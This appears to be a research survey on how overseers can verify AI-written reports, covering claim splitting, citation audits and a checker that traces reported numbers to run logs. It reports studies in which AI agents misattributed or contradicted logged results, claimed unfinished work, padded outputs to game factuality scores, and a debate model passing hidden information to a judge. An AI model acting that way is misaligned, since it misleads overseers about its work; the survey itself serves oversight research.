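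An earlier test suggests that splitting a statement may help mostly in the search for evidence. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier of that name, compared two ways of checking a statement against a given document. Verifiers either judged the statement whole or judged its parts, usually two to four, and accepted it only if the document supported every part. Splitting raised GPT-4's average balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, but lowered that of the best MiniCheck model by 1.4. It also took two to four times as much computation. The paper advises against splitting when the document is already at hand, but notes that it may still be necessary for finding the right documents.

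### Matching evidence to each claim

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether splitting helps when each claim comes with its own evidence. They split 399 multi-part rumours, posted on Twitter during breaking news, into 1,169 claims. Annotators read news articles from the time, marked the sentences relevant to each claim and judged the claim true, false or unverified. The language model Qwen3-14B then classified each whole rumour as true or false.

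| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Splitting clearly helped only when the model received both matched evidence and the correct verdict on every claim. With matched evidence alone, it did slightly worse than when it checked the rumour whole. This limits what the result offers oversight, because an overseer who already had a correct verdict on every part would have little left to do. On MMM-Fact, a fact-checking collection covering many subjects, neither matched evidence nor verdicts were available, and splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

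Akhter and colleagues also replaced the correct verdicts with model predictions. On a smaller test set, Qwen's predictions scored 0.596 with matched evidence but only 0.434 with repeated evidence. Another model was clearly worse at judging single claims, but it answered "unverified" for 35% of them, compared with Qwen's 16%. With matched evidence, its verdicts led to almost the same final score, 0.584, although the results varied a good deal between runs. Admitting uncertainty seems to do less harm to the final score than making a confident mistake. But the cautious model recognised only 4% of the false claims, compared with Qwen's 31%, so its caution would not have protected an overseer who accepted "unverified" claims.

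### A weak overseer with a long report

The trade-off suggests that splitting should help an overseer of a stronger AI system more than it helps an expert, because the overseer has more difficulty with the whole text, but only if the overseer finds the pieces easier to judge. A hospital manager who knows no pharmacology may be no more able to judge one sentence about converting micrograms than the page it came from. In that case, splitting adds errors without making the task easier. Even when splitting helps, a weak verifier can remain poor. Splitting improved AlignScore's results on WICE, but the verifier still accepted 34% of unsupported statements and only 48% of supported ones.

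False alarms also accumulate as the number of claims grows. If a verifier wrongly rejects a share *a* of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one claim in an entirely correct report of *n* claims is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims and flags a report if it rejects any claim. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a correct 50-claim report is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The chance is 18% for 10 claims and 98% for 200. To flag only 5% of correct 50-claim reports, the verifier could wrongly reject only about one true claim in a thousand. If its errors tend to occur together, for instance because many claims depend on one table that it has misread, it will flag fewer correct reports but raise several false alarms in each one it flags.

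An error rate of 2% is optimistic for current checkers. ElementCheck with GPT-5.1, described in the previous section, rejected about 33% of supported sentences. If those errors were independent, it would flag at least one sentence in more than 98% of entirely correct ten-sentence reports.

An overseer who rejects every flagged report would therefore reject most good ones, but flags are useful for deciding which claims to investigate. Suppose half of all 50-claim reports contain exactly one false claim, and the verifier catches 80% of false claims while wrongly rejecting 2% of true ones. If the verifier flags anything in a report, the chance that the report contains an error rises only from 50% to 59%. But a flagged claim has a 29% chance of being false, compared with 1% for a claim picked at random. Each report would produce about one false alarm on average, few enough for an overseer to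 investigate if there were some way to determine whether a flagged claim is true.

A more lenient rule would avoid most of these rejections but could let serious errors through. If a report passes whenever the evidence supports at least 95% of its claims, a report with 49 supported claims and one false one will pass, even if the false claim is that a drug is safe for children.

### True events in a false order

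A summary can mislead through the order of its events even when each event is accurate, much as a film montage can suggest a story that no single shot contains. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie on this principle. They started with 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes. For each one, they had GPT-4o mini list the events, shuffled the list, and had the model write a fluent summary in which each event appeared to follow from the one before. In their example, Mike is violent before Amy breaks up with him and goes out with John. In the reordered version, Amy goes out with John first, so she seems to have provoked the violence.

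Each summary has four false versions. In the easiest to detect, 80% to 90% of event pairs are in the wrong order, and in the hardest, 5% to 15% are. Two annotators examined 200 of these texts and found that nearly all changed the meaning of the original while keeping its events intact.

Zheng and colleagues used AUC to measure how well evaluators separated the accurate summaries from the false ones. AUC is the chance that an evaluator scores a random accurate summary above a random false one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore, with GPT-4o mini as its verifier, got 50.5%. The best method that checked one sentence at a time got 56.6%. When GPT-4o mini read the source and the whole summary, it got 64.2%, though only 58.6% on the hardest versions.

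Even a perfect verifier would not fix this problem in FActScore, because splitting the text removes the order of events and leaves a list of true claims. Methods that read the whole text do not have this limit. Among the Qwen models in the experiment, the AUC rose from 50.9% for the smallest to 63.5% for the largest, and current models may well do better.

Zheng and colleagues' own remedy, DoveScore, keeps the separate claims and adds a check of their order. It sorts claims into events and descriptions, such as "octopuses have three hearts", for which order does not matter. Let *S*_E and *S*_D be the shares of event claims and descriptive claims that the source supports, and α the share of all claims that describe events. *S*_O is the share of pairs of supported events that the text puts in the same order as the source. Then

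DoveScore = α × *S*_E × *S*_O + (1 − α) × *S*_D

Suppose a summary contains eight events and two descriptions, all true, but puts 7 of the 28 pairs of events in the wrong order. *S*_O is then 0.75, and the score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.80. Factual precision would be 100%.

DoveScore reached an AUC of 65.3%, far better than FActScore but only one point better than having the same model read the whole text. On the hardest versions it scored 57.9%, slightly worse than reading the whole text. It also cannot detect a false claim about cause when the events are in the right order, as they are in the hospital report's claim about converting units.

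### Namesakes and padding

Checking claim by claim can also give the wrong verdict when the claims are true of different people with the same name. Suppose a chatbot writes in a biography that Anna Berg was born in Oslo, won an Olympic medal for rowing and wrote a textbook on soil chemistry, but the rower and the chemist are two different women. The search finds a reliable page for every claim, so the biography gets a factual precision of 100% even though it describes no real person. A verifier could catch the mistake by requiring all the claims to match pages about the same person, but only if the pages give enough detail, such as dates of birth, to tell the two women apart.

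FActScore's published results give little evidence of how often such mix-ups happen, because the standard test uses only people who correspond to a single Wikipedia page. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adopted the same restriction for its larger set of biographies to avoid ambiguity.

Jiang and colleagues mainly studied padding. They trained two language models to fill biographies with trivial facts or repeat easy ones, to see how far this could raise a score. The larger model, Mistral-7B, had a FActScore of 54.0% when it wrote normally, 83.0% when it wrote trivia and 78.0% when it repeated itself. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% by writing trivia. Even when the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in a biography, enough padding could raise its score above that of the accurate original.

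Their filter, Core, selects which claims count before the verifier sees them. It never keeps two claims if one follows from the other, and it requires a set share of the claims it keeps to follow from the text. Within those limits, it chooses the claims with the greatest total weight. The weight of a claim *c* is

*w*(*c*) = −log *P*(*c* | trivial facts)

where the trivial facts are things that are true of practically everyone in the category, such as "X is a person" or "X breathes". A claim that was almost certain in advance has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. With the filter, Mistral-7B's normal biographies scored 49.6%, its trivia 36.2% and its repetitions 21.9%, while GPT-2's trivia fell to 0.7%.

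Core favors surprising claims, whether or not they are important. The number of the room where someone was born is hard to guess but rarely worth knowing, and an AI system could pad a report with accurate details like this. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter cannot prevent every way of inflating the score. Padding would not fool an overseer who investigates each failed claim instead of relying on a percentage, because true claims cannot make up for a false one. But it would still take up the overseer's time, and each extra claim could cause a false alarm.

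### What an accurate text leaves out

Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives a wrong dose in 3% of answers overall but in 20% of answers about infants. A report that gives only the 3% figure is accurate, so checking its claims will not reveal the higher error rate for infants.

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often omissions of this kind mislead in AI agents' discussions of moral dilemmas from Reddit and disputed news issues. They broke the background of each case into atomic claims, gave each agent some of them, and recorded which ones the agents still mentioned after each round. They then asked GPT-5 whether someone who knew only the surviving claims would get a misleading picture of the case. GPT-5 answered yes for 31% of the dilemmas and 34% of the news issues after one round, and for 64.5% and 58.4%, respectively, after three. The surviving claims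 all came from the original background, so a claim-by-claim check against that background would have passed them.

No agent in these discussions was told to mislead. The agents tended to keep general statements and drop specific ones, as ordinary summaries also do. In a separate test, the researchers chose dilemmas with a clear answer that a single model got right when it had all the facts. The group of agents got 19.2% of these wrong after discussing them. The figures for misleading pictures depend on GPT-5's judgement, but human annotators checked a related step, the labelling of facts as critical to a case, and agreed with the labels about 77% of the time.

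Wan and colleagues suggest that future systems keep a shared record of evidence and track caveats explicitly, but they have not tested this. An overseer could use such a record to check whether the final report includes each important caveat. But someone has to know about a caveat to record it. If only the AI system has examined the results for infants, the overseer may not know to ask about them.

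An AI system might also deliberately select among true statements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove in a mathematical model of debate that a debater can argue accurately enough to win while its choices also pass the judge information about a separate question. For example, a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe could choose evidence that also points to neglected maintenance. The theorem is about how much information reaches the judge and does not establish that the judge is persuaded. Also checking for a consistent slant across many rounds limits the effect but gives the judge more work.

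### Reading the whole text again

An overseer could try to catch reordering and omission by rereading the whole text after checking its claims. The MontageLie results suggest that this helps somewhat. It helps less when the text makes a false conclusion seem natural, as Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They showed 14 language models collections of accurate social media posts, chosen to suggest a rumour that none of the posts established. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the beginning of an attack and later reported his death. The model concluded that he had been the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths.

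Adding more readers did not solve the problem. Five copies of a model read the posts, and a judge model then read both the posts and the five reports. The judge still accepted more than half of the rumours, and so did a majority vote of the five. All the readers had seen the same posts, so their agreement added no new evidence.

Hu, He and colleagues got better results by checking the conclusion as a separate claim. Their monitor checks whether any post directly supports a conclusion, such as "the officer was the first victim", or whether the reader has to assume something. Giving the monitor's assessment to four models made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. This method still checks individual claims, but it includes those the text implies as well as those it states.

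The monitor looks for direct support in a single post, so it may also flag a sound conclusion that follows only from several posts together. Many conclusions in a research report depend on combining evidence in this way. The monitor also needs to be given the conclusion to check. The researchers supplied the rumour in their experiments, but an overseer has to work out what a report is leading its readers to believe. The hospital manager might ask whether the 3% figure applies to every group of patients, but a report on less familiar work may imply things that only an expert would notice.

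## What does a citation or quotation establish?

In the methods described so far, the checker has to find the evidence for each claim. Source grounding instead requires the AI system to attach a source to every claim it makes. This saves the overseer a search, but it also lets the system choose the evidence, so the overseer has to examine that choice as well as the claim.

Claim (a) in the hospital's report cites a published study for the figure of 8%. The hospital could ask five questions about that citation:

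- **Does the study exist?** The system may have invented the title or the link.
- **Is it on the right topic?** A study of chatbots that book appointments would not be.
- **Does it support this claim?** The 8% might cover errors of every kind, not only wrong doses.
- **Is it reliable?** The researchers might have tested only 25 answers and found two wrong doses.
- **Did the system leave out contrary sources?** Three larger studies might have found error rates near 20%.

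Software can often easily confirm that a cited study exists, but finding what the system omitted may require a new literature search. Most research has focused on citation support, meaning whether the source backs the specific claim.

### Citation precision and recall

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a framework, Attributable to Identified Sources, for judging whether a source supports a statement. In the version later auditors used, the judge puts "according to this source" in front of a sentence and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the resulting sentence.

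Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, built two measures on this test:

citation recall = (statements that their citations fully support) / (statements that need support)

citation precision = (citations that support their statement) / (all citations)

Suppose an answer has four sentences and five citations. The first sentence has two citations, each of which supports all of it. The second says that wrong doses are most common for infants and for drugs measured in micrograms, and it cites one study about infants and another about micrograms. The third has one citation, which doesn't support it, and the fourth has none. Two of the four sentences are fully supported, so recall is 50%. Four of the five citations count as correct, so precision is 80%. Both studies in the second sentence count because together they support the whole sentence and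 neither does so alone. If the microgram study were irrelevant, recall would fall to 25% and precision to 40%.

A system could raise its recall by citing every page on the web for every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added a measure called citation thoroughness, the share of the available support that an answer's citations point to. If the listed sources support the answer's sentences in ten places and the citations mark four of them, thoroughness is 40%.

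In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had 34 annotators audit four search engines that wrote their own answers, using 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that some systems copied closely from web pages, which made their sentences easy to support but often less relevant to the question.

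### Sources that do not exist

Invented references were the first citation problem to attract wide attention. In 2023, a court sanctioned a New York lawyer who had submitted a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten models and research agents gave in answer to research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, so those pages had probably never existed. (A real page that the archive never saved would wrongly count as invented.)

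Agents that gave more links did not necessarily give more reliable ones. Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question and had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3%. For OpenAI's agent, 10.1% of links failed, but 3.5% appeared to be invented and the rest of the failed links led to pages that had gone offline. An overseer can often read an archived copy of an offline page, but an invented link provides no evidence for the claim.

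This problem is largely fixable. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each link and looks for it in the archive, then let them correct their answers. The share of links that the tool confirmed as broken fell from 4.9–16.0% to below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20%, mostly because websites blocked it, though most of those pages seem to have been real. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may need less help. But a working link does not necessarily lead to a page that supports the claim.

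### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compares how often cited pages are on topic with how often they support the claim. Fourteen language models with a web search tool wrote research reports with citations, using 130 questions from two existing collections. Software matched each sentence to its citation and fetched the cited page. An AI judge then decided whether the first 5,000 characters of the page were on the same topic as the sentence, and separately whether the page supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

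For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were on topic, yet they supported just 48% of its claims. The three open models managed to produce a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions. An overseer who only opened each link and glanced at the page would have passed most of the unsupported claims.

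The researchers also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make before writing. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

At every depth, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues think models get worse at matching each fact to the page it came from as the number of pages grows.

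A small experiment suggests that reading more of each page has the opposite effect. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a model small enough to run on a laptop write cited briefs on 63 research questions. The share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58% when the model saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400. At either length, the model cited only about 40% of the papers that human researchers had cited on the same question, so seeing more text did not make it better at finding the right sources.

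Several choices in *Cited but Not Verified* probably make the models look worse than they were. When the judge was uncertain about a claim, it gave the claim zero, so the failures include inconclusive claims as well as contradicted ones. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, although it may have been meant only for the last one. If deeper searches led to longer passages between citations, this rule could explain part of the decline in the table.

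The samples may also be smaller than they seem. The models' success rates include 83.3%, 96.7% and 16.7%, which fit 30 questions per model, or a multiple of 30, but cannot come from 130 questions. In the experiment on search depth, some of Claude's percentages are consistent with fewer than 50 citations, so a difference of a few points between neighbouring rows means little. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions. They all work for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, and the results help make the case for an evaluation framework they built. Newer models have replaced most of the ones they tested.

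The newest models still overstate their sources, at least when describing earlier research. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models including GPT-6 Astra whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from papers that appeared after the models were trained, and the searches excluded those papers. In 43 cases, a model described a cited paper as answering the question completely or in all but one important respect. Independent checks found that 34 of these descriptions were wrong, because the paper differed from the question in several important respects.

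When Zyskind had the models check the descriptions against the cited papers as a separate task, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong ones. On a larger set of constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions and accepted 230 of 245 correct ones. The models could evidently judge the papers much better than their answers suggested, so an overseer may gain a lot by asking for a separate check of each citation.

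### Why audits disagree

Other audits from 2026 give very different figures. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, examined the short answers that Google places above its search results. They split 7,491 answers into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with all the pages the answer cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

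Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 of the model's verdicts, but some claims failed because of how the researchers collected the pages. The researchers did not read social media or video sites, and about 60% of the contradicted and unmentioned claims came from answers that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all of these claims, the failure rate would drop from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also failed often because the pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

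In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found far lower support in three open-source research systems. One AI agent searches, another takes notes and a third writes the report, so facts and citations can get lost between agents. Citation recall was 58.7% for the best system and 7.1% for the worst, which ran on a much smaller model and often attached precise invented statistics to real sources. Many failures in the other two systems were bookkeeping mistakes; for example, one system sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original pages. A claim with such a citation may well be true, but the overseer cannot trace it.

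The audits count different things, as the table shows.

| Audit | Systems | What had to support what | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search engines, 2023 | A sentence's own citations, the whole sentence | 51.5% |
| Venkit and colleagues | Five research agents, 2025 | Any listed source, each relevant statement | 2.5% to 87.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, 2026 | Any cited page, each claim | 89.0% |
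| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models, 2026 | The page attached to a sentence, its facts | 39% to 77% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source systems, 2026 | A sentence's own citations, the whole sentence | 7.1% to 58.7% |

Google's answers probably did best partly because they are short and because a claim could pass if any cited page supported it, even in vaguer terms. A reader who opens only the link beside a sentence would find support less often.

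The measured rate of unsupported citations also depends on the judge. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the same cited answers to five automatic judges. The failure rate, meaning the share of citations a judge called unsupported, ranged from about 3% to about 18%. On 208 human-labelled examples, the most lenient judge accepted 90% of supported claims but caught only 54% of unsupported ones, while GPT-4o accepted only 46% of supported claims but caught 92% of unsupported ones. The researchers attribute most of the higher failure rates to strict judges rejecting good citations. When they compared three of the judges in pairs, fewer than a third of the flags matched.

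Goo and colleagues suggest a way to limit false passes even with an imperfect judge. People first label *n* citations as unsupported. The judge gives each one a score for how well the source supports the claim, and the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To miss no more than a share α of unsupported citations, the software flags every new citation that scores no higher than the *k*th labelled one, where

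*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 labelled citations and a tolerance of 10%, *k* is 90. A new unsupported citation then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged. The guarantee holds even with a poor judge, but a poor judge will flag more supported citations.

The guarantee requires that new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. A system that had learned to make its unsupported citations look convincing would violate that condition, and training could accidentally encourage this. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent with a reward that gave 20% weight to an automatic score for citation quality. An agent trained this way might learn to cite accurately, or it might learn to write citations that score well even when they are unsupported.

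### Unreliable sources and missing ones

A source can support a claim and still be wrong. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored 3,996 cited web sources on eight measures of quality, including factual accuracy, objectivity, how recent the page is and whether anyone is accountable for it. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran detection software on the pages that four AI search engines cited, and the software flagged about 16% of the unique sources as written by AI. Such detectors make mistakes, and text written by AI may be accurate. But if an AI system cites a page that another AI system wrote from memory, the citation may not lead to anyone who observed or measured anything.

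Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the websites Google's answers cited was largely unrelated to whether the pages supported the claims. Readers can therefore learn little from a cited newspaper's reputation about whether it reported what the sentence says.

Omitted contrary sources are harder to check for, because an overseer can read every cited page without learning about them. Venkit and colleagues tested research agents with 168 questions on disputed subjects, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it included at least one statement on each side. Even by that lenient standard, the agents gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of the questions. The 55% was for GPT-5's agent, which had the best citations in the study. Some agents also listed many sources that they never cited (66% of the list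 in one case), which can make an answer look better researched than it is.

An overseer might ask a second AI system to look for contrary evidence, but the second system may favour the same literature as the first. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) compared language models' choices of papers to cite with those of eight human experts. Every model's choices were more concentrated on particular papers than chance would produce, but the experts' choices were not. The experts were choosing papers for an experiment, not for their own writing, so they may choose differently in practice. Still, when several models cite the same paper, their searches should not be counted as independent.

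### Why quotations are cheaper to check

To check a paraphrase, someone has to decide whether two different wordings mean the same thing, and automatic judges disagree a lot about this. A program can check an exact quotation by searching the source for the same characters, which takes very little computing and no understanding of either text. The overseer then only has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim in context. The program needs its own copy of the source, because a system that supplied both the quotation and the page could forge both.

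*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered a question and then quoted a passage from a page found by Google Search. When GopherCite wrote a quotation, the software let it choose only words that continued an exact passage from the page, so its quotations were exact. The researchers preferred quotations to links partly because a quotation saves the reader from searching a long page for the relevant sentence.

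Human raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. But Menick and colleagues warned that supported claims are not always true. The system did not check whether the pages its search returned were reliable, and it sometimes chose misleading quotations even from authoritative sources.

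An exact quotation can mislead if it stops too early. Suppose a study reports that chatbots gave a wrong dose in 8% of answers "once we had excluded questions about infants". A system could quote everything up to "answers", leaving out the exclusion, and the program would still find a perfect match. Hirsch and colleagues found that short extracts from a single page lost context they needed 3.8% of the time in one system and 6.4% in another. An AI judge made these assessments, and in a related task it agreed with human annotators 76% of the time.

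Extracts were still far more reliable than the notes that AI agents wrote from several pages. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the best of the three systems, 71% of the sampled sentences in such notes contained a factual or citation mistake. When the researchers gave extracts instead of notes to the agent that writes the final report, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, with no significant change in report quality. Quotations may therefore help an AI system cite accurately, as well as helping the overseer check it.

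### Answers built around quotations

*Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer identified only as Ray, proposes building an AI system's answers around quotations. Ray observes that people rarely open citation links because it is a nuisance. In Ray's design, the system finds a primary source and answers with an exact quotation, long enough for the reader to judge what it means. The system names the quotation's author, and the reader can expand the quotation into the full document. A fast, simple AI checks that the quotation is transcribed correctly.

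If the reader wants an explanation, the system writes one from the sources, checks each claim against them and labels its own inferences. For more important work, a stronger AI also looks for evidence on both sides and must quote that exactly too. Ray has written instructions that make Claude answer in roughly this way, but the post reports no test of whether this helps readers catch more errors.

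One commenter objected that the method works only when someone has already written the fact down explicitly and at a suitable level for the reader, so it cannot support a synthesis or an original argument. (It also cannot provide an outside source for the 3% in the hospital's report.) Ray accepted that most of what people want from language models is synthesis or original argument, and replied that the system could still check its synthesis against the sources and keep them in view. This would make a misreported source easier to notice, but the overseer would still have no quotation that contains the conclusion.

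Another commenter reported that Claude's chatbot had instructions to keep quotations under 15 words, apparently for copyright reasons. A quotation that short will often leave out context the reader needs.

### Conclusions that no source contains

Suppose the hospital's AI system cites two studies. One found that chatbots gave a wrong dose in 8% of answers, and the other found that half of all dosing errors came from converting units. The system concludes that teaching the hospital's chatbot to convert units will reduce its error rate to 4%. Both quotations are exact, both studies are sound, and the system has left nothing out.

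The conclusion could still be wrong, because the two studies may have tested different chatbots or drugs, and a chatbot that converts units correctly may make another mistake in the same calculation. An overseer who opens both studies will find the 8% and the half, but neither study reports the 4%.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and record how the evidence supports it, instead of only logging what the agent did. In this case, the record would show that the system had multiplied a figure from one study by a figure from the other. The overseer would know which step to question, but would still have to decide whether the multiplication was legitimate. A citation lets the overseer trust a source instead of the AI system, but neither study predicted an error rate of 4%, so anyone who accepts that figure is still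 trusting the system.

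## What can serve as the source when an AI reports its own work?

The 3% error rate in the hospital's report has no published source, so an overseer has to check it against the record of the run (the code, settings, logs and result files). This record is harder to use than a published page because it can contain many thousands of numbers, most of them with a terse label where a page would have a sentence. The system under examination also produced the record, and the overseer has no independent copy to compare it with.

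### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

Suppose the hospital's system tested five versions of the chatbot. The version it delivered gave a wrong dose in 6% of answers, and an earlier version, tested on easier questions, did so in 3%. If the report gives 3% for the delivered version, the system has misattributed a real result from a different run. If the report gives a number that no run produced, the system has fabricated it.

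Whether the AI misattributed the 3% figure or fabricated it, the hospital gets a chatbot that makes twice as many errors as expected. Better record-keeping might prevent misattribution, while a fabricated result casts doubt on everything else in the report. Misattribution is also easier to miss, because an overseer who searches the result files for 3% will find that figure.

### What happened when agents wrote papers

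*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on fifteen open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each problem, an agent received a scientific paper, its code and data, and a follow-up study proposed by one of the paper's authors. The agent had to run the experiments and write a new paper. GPT-6 Astra then judged each of the 135 resulting papers four times. Its integrity criteria included whether the reported numbers matched the logs and whether the code did what the paper described.

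Only 21 papers passed the integrity check: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. None of the other six agents' papers passed, and no paper met all the scientists' requirements. Of the 114 papers that failed the integrity check, 90 did not match their own code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 described work the agent had not completed.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined which criteria the papers had failed. The judge found mismatches between paper and code on 52% of the criteria that covered them. The corresponding figures were 38% for problems with tracing numbers and only 1% for results typed directly into the code. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions where the agent had run nine.

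### Where the unsupported numbers came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result. They found another 47 in the agent's files only as values for something else, and could not find the remaining 6. After correcting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but as values for something else.

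One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy in quantum simulation) of 0.9992 for the agent's new method, but that was the baseline method's result. Another gave 0.045 as an error, but that figure was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Other agents reported the result of one run as an average of three.

Checking whether a number appears anywhere in the files catches few of these mistakes. This check accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of the researchers' two samples and 95% in the other. The researchers also altered numbers from the papers by adding seven units in the last decimal place, and 88% of the altered numbers still appeared somewhere in the files.

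That last result weakens the case that agents mostly misplace real numbers. If most deliberately wrong numbers appear somewhere in the files, most invented ones probably would too, and the annotators would have labelled them as belonging elsewhere. In one paper, an agent reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the 1.57 in the files was the duration of a step in seconds. That match could easily be a coincidence. The 0.9992 is harder to explain as a coincidence, so agents clearly do misattribute some numbers, but we can't tell from the 81% how many they fabricated. The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a figure without saving it or taken it from earlier literature.

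### Matching a number to its result

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result a paper describes. It uses no language model and always gives the same verdict on the same files. It extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, together with the nearby text or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It ignores whole numbers and gives no verdict on numbers with only one significant digit, because they match too many unrelated entries. It would therefore skip the hospital's 3% but check 3.05%.

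The checker also lists the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, with their labels and file names. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's own prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

A number in the paper matches an entry if the entry rounds to it. The checker then measures how many words their contexts share. Let *C* be the set of content words around the number in the paper and *E* the set of words in the entry's label and file name. Then

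score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

Suppose *C* has 9 words, *E* has 11, and they share 4. Together they contain 16 different words, so the score is 4 / (4 × 3), or 0.33. The checker requires at least 0.12. A long, generic label scores poorly because it adds many words that do not overlap.

In a file with hundreds of similar results, a wrong number might score well by chance. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units above or below the number in the last decimal place. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

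In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was an entry of 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". Its score of 0.38 was higher than any decoy's, so the checker certified the number. In another paper, an agent reported 0.1000 as the result for one of its models. That number appears 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

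Comparing contexts catches most misattributed numbers. The decoys mainly protect against numbers that no experiment produced. The checker certified 1.3% of the altered numbers with the decoys and would have certified 18.9% without them.

### What "not verified" means

The checker certified 85 of the 211 hand-labelled numbers, and the annotators had traced 78 of those 85 (92%) to the right result. In papers held out for a final test, they had traced 27 of the 29 certified numbers to the right result, but the checker certified only 23% of the numbers in those papers, after correcting for the sampling. Most of the numbers it did not certify were also traceable (57% in the final test and 72% in the earlier sample). It often missed them because another entry scored higher, or because a sentence with several numbers shared too few words with any one label.

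The researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 label each number using its context, the checker's three best matches and the annotators' written guide. The table compares the methods on 129 numbers that they had not used for tuning. The sample contains more certified numbers than a typical paper does, so the table is useful for comparing methods but not for estimating error rates in whole papers.

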